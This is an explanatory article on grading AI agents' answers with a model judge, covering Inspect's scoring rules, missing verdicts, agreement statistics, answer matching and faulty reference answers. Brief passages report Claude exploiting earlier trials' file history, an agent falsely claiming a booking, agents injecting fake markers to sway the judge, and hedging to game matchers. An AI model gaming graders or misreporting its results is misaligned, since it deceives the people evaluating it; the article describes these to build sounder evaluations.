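# Grading AI agents' answers against human reference answers with a language model

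## How a batch evaluation with a model judge works

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it work through many steps using tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter. To measure how often an agent answers correctly, developers commonly give it a fixed batch of questions that people have already answered. The agent replies in free text, and having people grade several hundred replies is slow and expensive. Developers therefore use a second language model, the judge, to check whether each reply agrees with the human answer. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model.

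The judge's decision on one answer is its verdict, and the share of answers it passes is the pass rate. Developers want to know the agent's true accuracy, the share of answers that careful human graders would call correct. The pass rate can differ from the true accuracy because the judge makes mistakes. A less obvious cause is the choice of how to count cases where the agent crashed or the verdict came back garbled.

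Terminology varies between research groups, but the definitions in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) are a convenient starting point. A task is a single test with set inputs and criteria for success. In a question-answering test, a task is one question and its reference answer, which a person wrote or approved. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and the transcript is the full record of a trial, including tool calls and intermediate results. The outcome is the state of the agent's environment when the trial ends. The outcome may differ from what the agent says. For example, an agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation. A grader is any logic that scores some aspect of the agent's performance.

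A judge that compares final answers with references is therefore a limited kind of grader, because it checks the end of the transcript but not the outcome. It is suitable when the agent's only task is to produce an answer, but not when the task is to book a flight.

### Why use a model at all

The simplest grader is a line of code that tests whether the reply and the reference are the same string. This works well when the form of the answer is fixed in advance, as with the letter of a multiple-choice option, but in free text the same correct answer can be written in many ways. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains its use of a judge with an example in which the reference is "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and a model may reply "the FBI" or "F.B.I."

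Exact matching often rejects correct answers, such as "93.5%" when the reference is "93.5", but rarely accepts wrong ones. In tests on free-form questions, *CLEV* (2025) found 17.0 to 34.7% false rejections and at most 0.7% false acceptances. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, had people label 1,288 answers from eight models and compared automatic grades with the human labels. Exact matching had a correlation of 0.22 with the labels. F1, a softer score that counts shared words, reached 0.40, and the best of three judge models reached 0.85.

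Loosening the match can prevent correct answers from being rejected, but it can also let wrong ones through. One of the text-matching graders in the UK AI Security Institute's *Scorers* looks for the reference anywhere in the reply. If the reference is "Federal Bureau of Investigation", this grader would accept "the FBI, that is, the Federal Bureau of Investigation", but also "it was certainly not the Federal Bureau of Investigation".

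Rigid grading of numbers can also penalise correct answers. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research. A researcher at Anthropic then found that the grader penalised "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had results nobody could reproduce exactly. After the fixes, and with less restrictive software around the model, the score rose to 95%. Several things changed together, so the effect of the grading fixes alone is unknown.

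A model judge handles most of this variety, but it costs more than code, its verdicts can change from one run to the next, and someone has to check them against human judgments. Anthropic therefore recommends using code wherever it suffices, models where grading needs to be more flexible, and human graders sparingly, to check the other two.

A judge can also grade without a reference. It receives only the question and the reply, so it must work out the right answer before marking, which is harder. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) cites a finding by the creators of VerifyBench, a collection of human-labelled answers for testing judges, that judges' accuracy fell by 5 to 18 percentage points when the reference was withheld. Judging without a reference makes most sense where no answer key could exist, such as when grading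 whether a support agent showed empathy.

In a third arrangement, common on public leaderboards for chat models, the judge picks the better of two replies. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) describes one such test, Arena-Hard, in which a judge compares each model's replies to 500 prompts with those of a fixed older model. Because some judges favour whichever reply comes first, evaluators often run each comparison in both orders. The result is a ranking, or a win rate against the older model, which is useful for open requests such as "write me a cover letter". It doesn't show whether the replies are correct, because one can win even when both are wrong.

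### From question to verdict

*Inspect*, an open-source framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, carries out the whole procedure, and its parts correspond closely to the steps. If a developer has 400 questions, they form a dataset, a table with one column for the input and one for the target, which is either the reference answer or guidance on what a good answer must contain. In one row, the input might be a question about the year in which the firm that built a certain bridge went bankrupt, and the target might be "1931".

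A component called a solver then runs the agent on each row. The agent searches, opens pages, may research the wrong firm for a while, and ends with a message such as "The builder filed for bankruptcy in March 1931, two years after the bridge opened." Inspect saves this record in a log. Each trial should start from a clean environment, because in some internal tests Anthropic observed Claude gaining an unfair advantage by looking through the saved file history of earlier trials.

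Next, something has to decide which words in the final message are the answer. There are several ways to do it:

- The developer can tell the agent to end with a line in a fixed form, such as "ANSWER: 1931", and let code pick it out.
- A separate model can do the extraction. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) one model call copies out the final answer, or writes "ABSTAIN" if the tested model declined to give one, and only then does a grader compare it with the reference.
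- The judge can extract the answer itself. The judge prompt in *OpenResearcher* (2026), a project on research agents, makes this the first field of the judge's reply, with "None" for a response that contains no exact final answer.

Inspect's standard judge skips answer extraction and receives the agent's whole final message. When an evaluation does extract answers, mistakes in extraction are easy to overlook because a badly extracted answer looks the same as a wrong one in the totals.

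According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Model Grading*, the judge's standard prompt contains the question, the agent's answer, the criterion (the reference, or guidance on what the answer must contain) and a set of instructions. Any rubric, meaning the written rules for which answers earn which grade, goes in the instructions. They also require the judge to reason first and then finish with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. The prompt encloses each field in markers that carry a random code, new for every request. An agent might put a fake end-of-answer marker in its answer, followed by instructions to grade it favorably, but the fake marker will lack the right code because the agent wrote the answer before the code existed.

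Other prompts are narrower. The prompt in *OpenResearcher* forbids the judge from working on the problem itself or arguing for a different answer, so the judge can only compare the answer with the reference. In *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (2026), the judge receives the question, a list of acceptable references and the answer, and returns a single true-or-false field. What should count as a match, such as whether "early 1931" agrees with "1931", is a separate question.

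If the developer doesn't name a judge, Inspect defaults to using the model under test to grade its own answers. Someone comparing two versions of an agent built on different models would then change the judge along with the agent, probably without noticing. Inspect has a setting that raises an error instead when no judge is named.

Code has to extract a verdict from the text of the judge's reply. Inspect looks for the last "GRADE:" in the reply, so that a grade the judge quotes while reasoning does not count. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, tries six patterns in order, starting with a verdict in a formal box and ending with the last appearance of "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the text.

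A bug in the code that parses the judge's verdicts can ruin a whole evaluation. In an early run for *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the parser searched for the string "CORRECT" first, which also matches "INCORRECT". It returned 190 CORRECT, 10 RETRACTED and no INCORRECT verdicts, which gave a very small model an initial accuracy of 100% on trivia questions. The researchers caught the bug because they had read transcripts with wrong answers in them. They decided that in future they would look for impossible counts before trusting any label, which takes a minute.

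Parsing can also fail outright. In one pilot study, Ayyagari could not parse about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's free-text verdicts. For the main study, he switched to structured output, in which the service that runs the model restricts the reply to a fixed set of fields and values.

Finally, the framework converts the grades to numbers and averages them. By the defaults in the UK AI Security Institute's *Custom Scorers*, a correct answer is worth 1, a partly correct one 0.5, and an incorrect or missing one 0, and the pass rate is the mean, though with half marks this is strictly an average score. The default conversion also turns the word "pass" into 0, so a custom grader that outputs "pass" for correct answers will have them counted as incorrect.

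The Autorubric framework (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) splits the rubric into separate criteria, calls each judge once per criterion, and combines the votes into a weighted score, rather than asking one judge for one overall verdict. This suits long reports better than one-line answers.

### Trials that end without a verdict

In a batch of 400 trials, some usually go wrong. Suppose that 20 produce no verdict and the judge passes 236 of the other 380. The pass rate is 62.1% (236/380) if the developer leaves out the 20, and 59.0% (236/400) if they count as fails. Counting them as passes, which few people would defend, gives 64.0% (256/400). These rates differ only because of how the developer treats the missing verdicts, yet many claimed improvements are smaller than the 3.1-point gap between the first two.

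Inspect's rule, in the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy*, depends on whose output failed. If the agent returned nothing, refused, or ignored the required format, the fault is the agent's and the trial stays in the denominator as a fail. If the judge's reply contains no readable grade, the measuring instrument failed, and Inspect marks the trial as unscored and leaves it out. Crashes are a third category, errors, and these also drop out by default, provided the run continues at all. (The standard setting stops the whole run at the first one.)

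In the institute's example, four trials produce one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one error and one unreadable verdict. Reported accuracy is 1/2 because only the two graded answers count. If the error had occurred while the agent was working, the developer could have set Inspect to grade what the agent had produced by then. Accuracy would be 1/3 if that partial work were graded incorrect.

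The attribution rule is sensible, but leaving trials out assumes that they would have passed at the same rate as the rest. Some evidence on crashes suggests otherwise. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran the same model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of technical computing tasks, under six limits on memory and processing power. Under the strictest limits, 5.8% of runs failed because of the infrastructure. Tripling the allowance cut that to 2.1%, but the success rate changed by no more than the noise, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Counting such crashes as fails is more accurate than dropping them.

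With no limits, infrastructure failures fell to 0.5% and the score was 6 points higher than under the strictest setting. The extra memory let the agent use approaches that had been impossible under tighter limits, which made the test easier. A crash caused by a tight memory limit therefore depends on both the agent and the machine, and no rule for counting crashes can separate their effects.

The UK AI Security Institute warns in *Handling Errors* that rerunning failed trials can give some questions extra chances to pass, if a bug in the agent occurs only on certain kinds of question. The institute advises checking afterwards whether the retried trials have noticeably different results. Asking the judge again after an unreadable verdict, as in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, is safer because the agent's answer stays the same. Inspect's built-in judges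 do not retry unreadable verdicts.

Unreadable verdicts are a minor problem when the judge is capable and the reply format is fixed. Zhang and Martinez collected 52,500 judgments from seven openly available models and could parse 94.2% of them. They computed each judge's total error rate (the rate at which it accepts wrong answers plus the rate at which it rejects correct ones) with the unreadable verdicts counted as passes, counted as fails, and dropped. The choice changed the total by less than 0.02 for five of the seven judges and by 0.061 at most. The unreadable verdicts were concentrated in the smallest model, which produced them 23% of the time.

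The same problem arises when a judge deliberately abstains. Anthropic suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide, which discourages invented verdicts. Autorubric has an equivalent "cannot assess" verdict and lets the user skip such cases, score them zero, give partial credit or fail them. Judges presumably abstain more on hard questions, so skipping those cases would leave a larger share of easy questions in the batch. A developer should choose the rule before the run and publish the number of unscored and failed trials next to the pass rate.

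### Checking the judge against people

Even when all 400 trials end with a readable verdict, some verdicts are wrong. To learn how many, the developer takes a random sample of 100 answers from the batch and has people grade them as well. Such a doubly graded sample is a calibration set. Suppose it comes out like this:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People say correct** | 54 | 6 | 60 |
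| **People say wrong** | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| **Total** | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The 8 wrong answers that the judge passed are false passes. The 6 correct answers that it failed are false fails.

True accuracy is the total of the first row, 60%, and the pass rate is the total of the first column, 62%. The small gap may make the judge look more accurate than it is. The judge misgraded 14 answers, but the pass rate is off by only two points because the 8 false passes and the 6 false fails nearly cancel. The errors don't cancel for anyone looking at single answers, since 8 of the 62 answers that passed, or about one in eight, are wrong.

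Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, here 54 of 60, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails, here 32 of 40, or 0.80. Separating the two matters because they measure different errors. This judge is somewhat too lenient, since it passes one wrong answer in five and fails one correct answer in ten.

Youden's J combines them into one number:

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1 = 0.90 + 0.80 - 1 = 0.70$$

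J is the share of correct answers a judge passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. A judge that passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones therefore has a J of 0.7. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that passes everything or decides by coin toss has a J of 0, because it is as likely to pass a wrong answer as a correct one. For the seven judges that Zhang and Martinez tested on the easier part of VerifyBench, the measured error rates imply J values from about 0.09 to 0.91.

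Raw agreement is the share of answers on which people and the judge agree, here 54 plus 32, or 86%. It is a poor figure to rely on because a useless judge can score well on it. A judge that passed every answer would agree with people on 60% of this sample, and on 95% of a batch in which the agent was right 95% of the time.

Kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by luck. People call 60% of the answers correct and the judge passes 62%. If the two sets of grades had nothing to do with each other, they would coincide on a pass in 0.60 × 0.62 = 37.2% of cases and on a fail in 0.40 × 0.38 = 15.2%, together 52.4%. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond that level, as a share of the most that was achievable:

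$$\kappa = \frac{0.86 - 0.524}{1 - 0.524} \approx 0.71$$

When Rao and Callison-Burch had two judge models assess reports from AI research systems against a long list of criteria, the judges agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.53.

J and kappa happen to be almost equal in the running example, but they can differ widely when the share of correct answers changes. If the same judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, grades a better agent that is right 90% of the time, raw agreement rises to 89% and J stays at 0.70, but kappa falls to about 0.53. Kappa falls because, with so many correct answers in the batch, chance alone would now produce agreement on 76% of all answers.

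## Deciding whether an answer matches the reference

To grade an answer against a reference, the judge has to decide whether the two are equivalent. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, call this task answer matching. An answer matches if, in the context of the question, it means the same as the reference or serves equally well in its place. Verifying is a different task: deciding whether the answer is correct at all. Write $Q$ for the question, $R$ for the agent's response, $a$ for the reference answer and $A_Q$ for the set of all correct answers. The two conditions are then

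$$\text{matching: } R \equiv a \text{ given } Q \qquad\qquad \text{verifying: } R \in A_Q$$

Whether two answers match depends on the question. "March 1931" and "1931" match if the question asks for a year, but not if it asks for a month.

An agent's wrong answer can match the reference if the reference contains the same mistake. A correct answer can also fail to match, if the question has two correct answers and the reference gives only the other one.

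### Why matching is usually easier

The argument for giving the judge a reference has four premises:

1. Verifying an answer is about as hard as answering the question.
2. A reference removes that difficulty by stating the correct answer.
3. The remaining work, such as recognising a paraphrase or converting a unit, is easy for a language model.
4. The question has only one correct answer, apart from differences in wording, so an answer that doesn't match is wrong.

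Chandak and colleagues found that models of various sizes verified answers about as accurately as they produced them on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Checking an answer is much easier than producing one in some other tasks, such as sudoku. In their test, a model earned credit for a question only if it accepted the right option and rejected every wrong one. A judge that grades one answer at a time has an easier task, so the result may overstate how hard verifying is.

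Comparing two answers can also be difficult. Deciding whether two mathematical proofs are equivalent, for instance, takes real expertise.

The argument fails when a question has many valid answers. Suppose the task is to produce a graph, meaning a set of points joined by lines, that contains a closed loop. A triangle and a square are both correct, but if the reference is a triangle, a judge that only matches will fail the square. The developer can't list every acceptable graph, because there are infinitely many. Even comparing two large graphs is awkward, because the same structure can appear with its points labelled differently. Verifying the answer is simple, since a few lines of code could follow the lines and look for a loop, and would do it better than any judge.

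Ordinary factual questions can have the same problem. *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025) is a test of web research in Chinese. Its question writers started from a single fact and added conditions meant to rule out every other answer. The researchers ran strong AI systems on 404 candidate questions and had people check whether any different answer also met all the conditions. They dropped 115 of the questions as ambiguous.

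A match with the reference is stronger evidence that an answer is correct than a mismatch is that it is wrong. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) compared a reference-based judge with human labels on 624 answers. The judge passed 5 answers that humans had labeled wrong and failed 66 that humans had labeled correct. Most of those 66 errors occurred where the list of references was incomplete.

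### How much the reference helps

Chandak and colleagues measured the benefit with Scott's pi, which is similar to kappa but calculates chance agreement from the average of the two graders' pass rates. In the running example, that average is 61%, so chance agreement is 0.61² + 0.39², or 52.4%. Pi is then 0.71, the same as kappa to two decimal places.

The answers in MATH are numbers or formulas, which a rule-based program can check reliably. The researchers took this program's grades as the truth and compared model judges with it on one model's answers to the hardest problems:

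| Judge | Parameters | Reference given? | Scott's pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.7 billion | Yes | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | No | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | Yes | 0.98 |

Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size. With the reference, the small model graded far better than a model nearly 400 times its size did without one. The two DeepSeek rows use the same model as the judge, so they isolate the effect of the reference.

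Short formulas are easy to match, so the researchers also tested answers in ordinary language. They took questions from MMLU-Pro and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions, and removed the multiple-choice options. Four models wrote free-form answers, giving 800 responses on MMLU-Pro and 792 on GPQA-Diamond. Two of the researchers independently graded the responses, using web search and calculators. They also marked whether each question was specific enough to answer without the options and whether it had a single correct answer. Only 493 of the 800 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions met both criteria, and many of the law, psychology and history questions did not.

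On the remaining questions, the best models at matching answers to the reference agreed with a human grader about as well as the two human graders agreed with each other. Even a model with 4 billion parameters came close. Models that judged answers without a reference did worse, and more than 80% of the errors made by the two strongest of these were wrong answers marked correct.

The human graders also compared each response with the reference, since few people could verify answers across so many subjects. The study therefore shows that models match answers to references much as people do, but not that the references were right. It covers only questions with a single answer.

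A reference answer can make a language model much less likely to accept a wrong answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two weaker models' answers to ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair in both orders for a total of 20 judgments. With the standard prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20. That number fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when they gave it a reference answer.

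GPT-4, not a person, had written those references in a separate step, without seeing the answers it would later grade. It could evidently solve many of the problems, but wrong answers in its prompt misled it. Even when it solved the problem first, it often repeated the mistake in the answer it was grading. Ten questions are too few for precise rates, and current models solve such problems easily, but the danger remains for questions that are hard for the judge. For example, *LiveBench* found in its 2024 tests that GPT-4 Turbo made far too many errors when it graded competition mathematics and logic puzzles without a reference.

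### A widely used grading prompt

Many developers reuse an existing prompt for matching. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) published one with *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-written academic questions. BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of agents that search the web for obscure facts, adopted it. The judge receives the question, the agent's response and the reference, and then works through four steps:

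1. **Extract.** The judge copies out the final answer. From "The builder filed for bankruptcy in March 1931, two years after the bridge opened", it would copy "March 1931".
2. **Compare.** It looks for meaningful differences between the extracted answer and the reference, "1931". The only difference is the month, which the question didn't ask for.
3. **Explain.** It writes down why the answer is correct or incorrect. As in the *OpenResearcher* prompt, it may not solve the problem itself or argue for another answer.
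4. **Decide.** It writes "yes" if the answers match or, for numerical problems, if they differ by a small margin. It writes "no" if it finds any inconsistency, ambiguity or lack of equivalence.

The last field records the agent's stated confidence, or 100% if it didn't state one. This number doesn't affect the verdict.

Extraction is harder when an agent produces long output. In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) ran a data-analysis agent on 153 questions with numerical answers. A human reviewer judged 72 of the agent's answers correct. The agent tended to end with suggestions for next steps, so the last number in its output was often not its answer. A program that took the last number recognised only 26% of the correct answers. A program that first looked for the passage most relevant to the question recognised 86%, and a model that read the whole output recognised 97%. None of the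 three methods marked a wrong answer as correct.

Those results depended on a follow-up message, which the researchers' software sent up to twice when the agent's output contained no clear answer. The message asked the agent to reply with only the number. In the output produced before these messages, the model recognised only 35% of the correct answers, so asking the agent for a clear final answer made more difference than replacing the better program with a model.

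The prompt lets the judge see the reference while it extracts the answer. If a response mentions both 1931 and 1932, the judge may copy out whichever one matches. Extracting the answer in a separate call that leaves out the reference avoids this.

Even with the ban on solving the problem, the comparison itself can require mathematics. Phan and colleagues give an example in which the reference and the model's answer are

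$$\frac{\cos(\pi/n)}{2\,(1+\cos(\pi/n))} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\cot(\pi/n)}{2\cot(\pi/2n)}$$

The two expressions look different but are equal. For example, both equal 1/6 when $n = 3$. To prove they are equal for every $n$, the judge has to apply a trigonometric half-angle identity, which it can do in the explanation it writes before giving its verdict.

Other developers have kept most of the BrowseComp prompt's structure but changed the rule for deciding. In the prompt for BrowseComp-Plus, a variant with a fixed collection of documents, the grader checks whether the answers are semantically equivalent and allows "string variations" of the reference, according to the copy in *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (2026). In the version in *DAGent* (2026), the grader may answer "no" only if the answer is factually incorrect, lacks essential identifying information or contradicts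 the reference. An ambiguous answer fails under the original wording but may pass under this one. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) accepts abbreviations and aliases but rejects imprecise or partly correct answers. Pass rates from tests that all use "the BrowseComp prompt" may therefore not be comparable.

### Hard cases

Some answers are hard to grade even with a good prompt. To find them, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, graded each response ten times, with the judge set to produce highly varied output, and then read the responses whose grades differed most. These often involved extra information, approximate numbers, hedges or refusals.

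The following verdicts are defensible on a pass-or-fail scale:

| The question asks for | Reference | Agent's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The longitude of Lilongwe | 33.7738 | 33.77 | Pass |
| The length of a bridge | 500 metres | 0.5 km | Pass |
| The length of a bridge | 500 metres | 500 feet | Fail |
| The year a firm went bankrupt | 1931 | Early 1931 | Pass |
| The year a firm went bankrupt | 1931 | The early 1930s | Fail |
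| The year a firm went bankrupt | 1931 | 1931 or 1932 | Fail |
| The year a firm went bankrupt | 1931 | 1931, two years after its bridge opened (in fact three) | Pass |
| The three firms that built a bridge | Firms A, B and C | Firms A and B | Fail |
| The year a firm went bankrupt | 1931 | "I could not find the year" | Fail, but count separately |

**Rounding.** The right tolerance depends on the question. Chandak and colleagues allow a relative error of up to 1% and Zheng and Hsu allow 3%, while the *Humanity's Last Exam* prompt lets the judge decide what counts as a "small margin". One percent is reasonable for a measured length, but applied to years it would accept 1920 for a bankruptcy in 1931. Haas and colleagues solved this by writing an acceptable range into each numerical reference, such as 33.7586 to 33.8022 for the longitude of Lilongwe. This change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score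 on the same 1,073 questions from 56.5 to 58.4, with no change to the model. The score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those the model attempted.

Judge models differ in how they treat units. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports a hand check of 100 mathematics gradings, in which Gemma 2 27B had a false-pass rate of 15% and no false fails, while GPT-4o had a false-fail rate of 10% and no false passes. All the errors involved units. A judge should accept a correct conversion but reject a wrong unit. It can accept a missing unit if the question already specifies one, as in "how many metres". For questions about financial reports, *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) allows conversions that the context supports but requires the correct sign, because the sign distinguishes a loss from a gain.

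**More and less specific answers.** An answer should contain at least as much information as the reference. In the prompt that Chandak and colleagues used, "Labrador" matches the reference "dog". By the same rule, "dog" would not match the reference "Labrador". The question can override this rule. If it asks only for the decade, "the 1930s" is a complete answer and the reference "1931" is too specific.

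Answers more detailed than the reference raise another problem, because the reference can't be used to check the extra detail. The prompt in *ContextBudget* (2026) tells the judge to accept a more detailed answer only if the additional information is correct. The judge then has to verify that information from its own knowledge, which the reference was meant to make unnecessary.

**Hedges.** An answer such as "1931 or 1932" should fail because the agent hasn't chosen one. If such answers passed, an agent could raise its pass rate by listing more candidates. "Probably 1931" and "1931, although one newspaper gives 1932" should both pass because they commit to one year. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that naming several candidates generally didn't raise scores, but one matcher with only 2 billion parameters gave inflated scores.

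**False additions.** A mistake in a side remark, such as how long the bridge had been open, leaves the answer to the question intact. A mistake about what the question asks for is more serious. Feng and colleagues call this a material error and cut the answer's score to a quarter. Suppose the agent researched the wrong firm, which also went bankrupt in 1931, and named it in its answer. The answer should fail because it names the wrong builder, but a judge that extracts only "1931" will pass it.

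When every statement in a response matters, as in medical advice, developers need a separate check for false statements that aren't in the reference, because a short reference contains too little information to identify them.

If the question asks for three firms, an answer that names only two is incomplete and should fail. Some developers would rather give partial credit, which requires a finer scale than pass or fail. A list with an extra, wrong firm should also fail, but it would pass under a rule that only requires the answer to cover everything in the reference. The grading instructions should therefore specify whether extra items count against the answer.

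A refusal counts as a fail, as it does under Inspect's rule. It is still worth recording separately, because an agent that admits it found nothing is less misleading than one that invents an answer. SimpleQA's grading prompt has a "not attempted" grade for this purpose.

Refusals are sometimes hard to recognise. In an example from Haas and colleagues, a model was asked how many years a television character had worked in his department, and the reference answer was 7. The model replied that the show gives no exact number but that he had been there for a very long time. This could be a refusal or a false claim about the show, and the judge graded it inconsistently when run repeatedly. The answer fails either way, but the developer has to decide in advance whether to count such a reply as a refusal or a false claim. If the reference answer is that the information doesn't exist, a reply that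 says so matches it and should pass.

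## When the reference is wrong, incomplete or disbelieved

Even a judge that matches answers to references perfectly measures accuracy only if the references are sound. A reference can be false, out of date, or true but missing other correct answers. These faults mostly lower pass rates, often more for a better agent than for a weaker one. Some judges also reject references that contradict what they learned in training, which adds a different kind of error.

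### How each fault biases the pass rate

Suppose that a bridge builder went bankrupt in 1931, but the person who wrote the reference typed "1913". A judge that follows this reference fails every correct answer and passes only an agent that makes the same mistake. If the judge makes no errors of its own, the effect on the whole batch is

$$\text{pass rate} - \text{true accuracy} = -f\,(a - m)$$

Here $f$ is the share of references that are false, $a$ is the share of the affected questions that the agent answers correctly, and $m$ is the share on which it gives the same wrong answer as the reference.

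When a typing error makes a reference false, $m$ is close to zero. If 20 of 400 references are false in this way, an agent that is right 60% of the time loses 3 percentage points, one that is right 90% of the time loses 4.5, and one that is always right scores 95%. If the reference repeats a popular misconception, $m$ can exceed $a$, and the false reference then raises the pass rate of agents that make the same mistake.

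An incomplete reference causes false fails but no false passes, so it always biases the pass rate downwards. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 1,832 real Google searches, more than half of them ambiguous. One search was for the female singer on "Gimme Shelter", who was Merry Clayton on the recording and Lisa Fischer on tour. The researchers graded each model's answers against one randomly chosen correct answer, and then against all of them. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 59.1% with one reference and 75.6% with all, while the much weaker OLMo2-7B scored 33.9% and 44.8%. The stronger model lost more points (16.5 against 10.9) because it had more correct answers that could be marked wrong, but both models lost a little under a quarter of their passes.

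When a task has very many acceptable answers, a reference may not help the judge at all. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a reference raised a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) from 0.645 to 0.919 on questions with one correct answer. On summaries of articles, its balanced accuracy was 0.552 with a reference summary and 0.565 without one.

An agent can be marked correct for an outdated answer if the reference is also outdated. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a 2023 test whose reference answer for the most populous country is still China, so an agent that correctly answers "India" is marked wrong. From five older benchmarks, they selected the questions whose answers change over time and looked up current answers with an automated web search. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of these references no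 longer matched the answers the search found. Some of the mismatches come from errors in the search, which was right about 90% of the time in a manual check.

Jiang and colleagues also counted how often a model gave the current answer and was marked wrong for it. This happened on 17 to 24% of the time-sensitive questions for GPT-4o-mini, depending on the benchmark, and 8 to 14% for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o-mini's rate was probably higher because it knew more current facts. Jiang and colleagues suggest that newer models are affected more, but these two came out in the same month. An agent that can search the web would presumably be marked wrong even more often.

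### An audit of one answer key

Expert-written references can contain many errors. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had specialists check all 2,500 questions of *Humanity's Last Exam*, with help from several language models. They found that 668 questions (27%) were sound as released, revised 1,143 (46%), and could not settle the other 689 (28%).

Many revisions changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so we can't conclude that 73% of the references were wrong. The models' results give a better estimate. After the corrections, seven models gained 8 to 12 points across all the text-only questions, and 30 to 40 points on those where the question or the reference had changed. For most of the models, the first gain is about 26% of the second, which implies that roughly a quarter of the questions had a fault that could affect grading.

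One faulty reference answer was about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. The question was how often the target accepts when both are the same model. The reference answer was "less than always", because of small numerical differences between hardware operations. The specialists changed it to "always", because the acceptance probability is the ratio of the two models' probabilities, capped at 1, and those probabilities are equal when the models are the same.

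Correcting these faults helped the top scorer on the original test less than it helped a weaker model. Gemini 3 Pro rose 7.8 points from 40.4%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 rose 11.5 points from 24.9%. On the revised questions alone, Gemini rose from 19.0% to 48.9% and DeepSeek from 7.9% to 47.5%, ending nearly level. Gemini may have scored higher before the corrections because it shared some of the question writers' mistakes, had seen the published answers in training, or worked out what badly written questions meant. A better agent therefore loses more from faulty references only if it doesn't also match them more often. The specialists also used models' answers as evidence, so the corrected references may favour answers that models tend to give.

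Error rates in reference answers vary widely between tests. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic graders, cites a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming test, are wrong. Feng and colleagues checked the reference lists for 52 factual questions and found 11 partly wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a set of tax problems whose reference answers came from a program that had left out one rule. Adding the rule changed 27 of the 300 answers.

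### Judges that reject the reference

So far the judge has followed the reference, even when the reference was wrong. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges do this by replacing true references with false ones. The test used about 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (Google searches), PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and SciQ (school science), and 452 from FreshQA, which labels questions by how quickly their answers change.

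They made false references in two main ways. A random swap borrows an answer of the same type from another question. For the best goalkeeper of the 2006 football World Cup, it replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. A plausible swap uses a believable mistake written by GPT-5, in this case another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann. GPT-4o then wrote one answer to agree with the true reference and one to agree with the false one, which gives four pairings:

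| Reference | Answer | Verdict if the judge follows the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon (true) | Buffon | Pass |
| Buffon (true) | Joyce John II | Fail |
| Joyce John II (false) | Buffon | Fail |
| Joyce John II (false) | Joyce John II | Pass |

Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with the last column, not with the facts. Thirteen judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families graded the pairs with SimpleQA's prompt. Random swaps lowered the accuracy of every judge on every dataset, and SciQ produced the largest drops for most of them. These are results for five of the judges on SciQ with random swaps:

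| Judge | Change in accuracy (points) | Passes answers that match the false reference | Passes true answers that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −48.7 | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-3-30B | −49.3 | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | −13.8 | 94.4% | 25.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | −57.6 | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5 | −2.3 | 98.8% | 8.2% |

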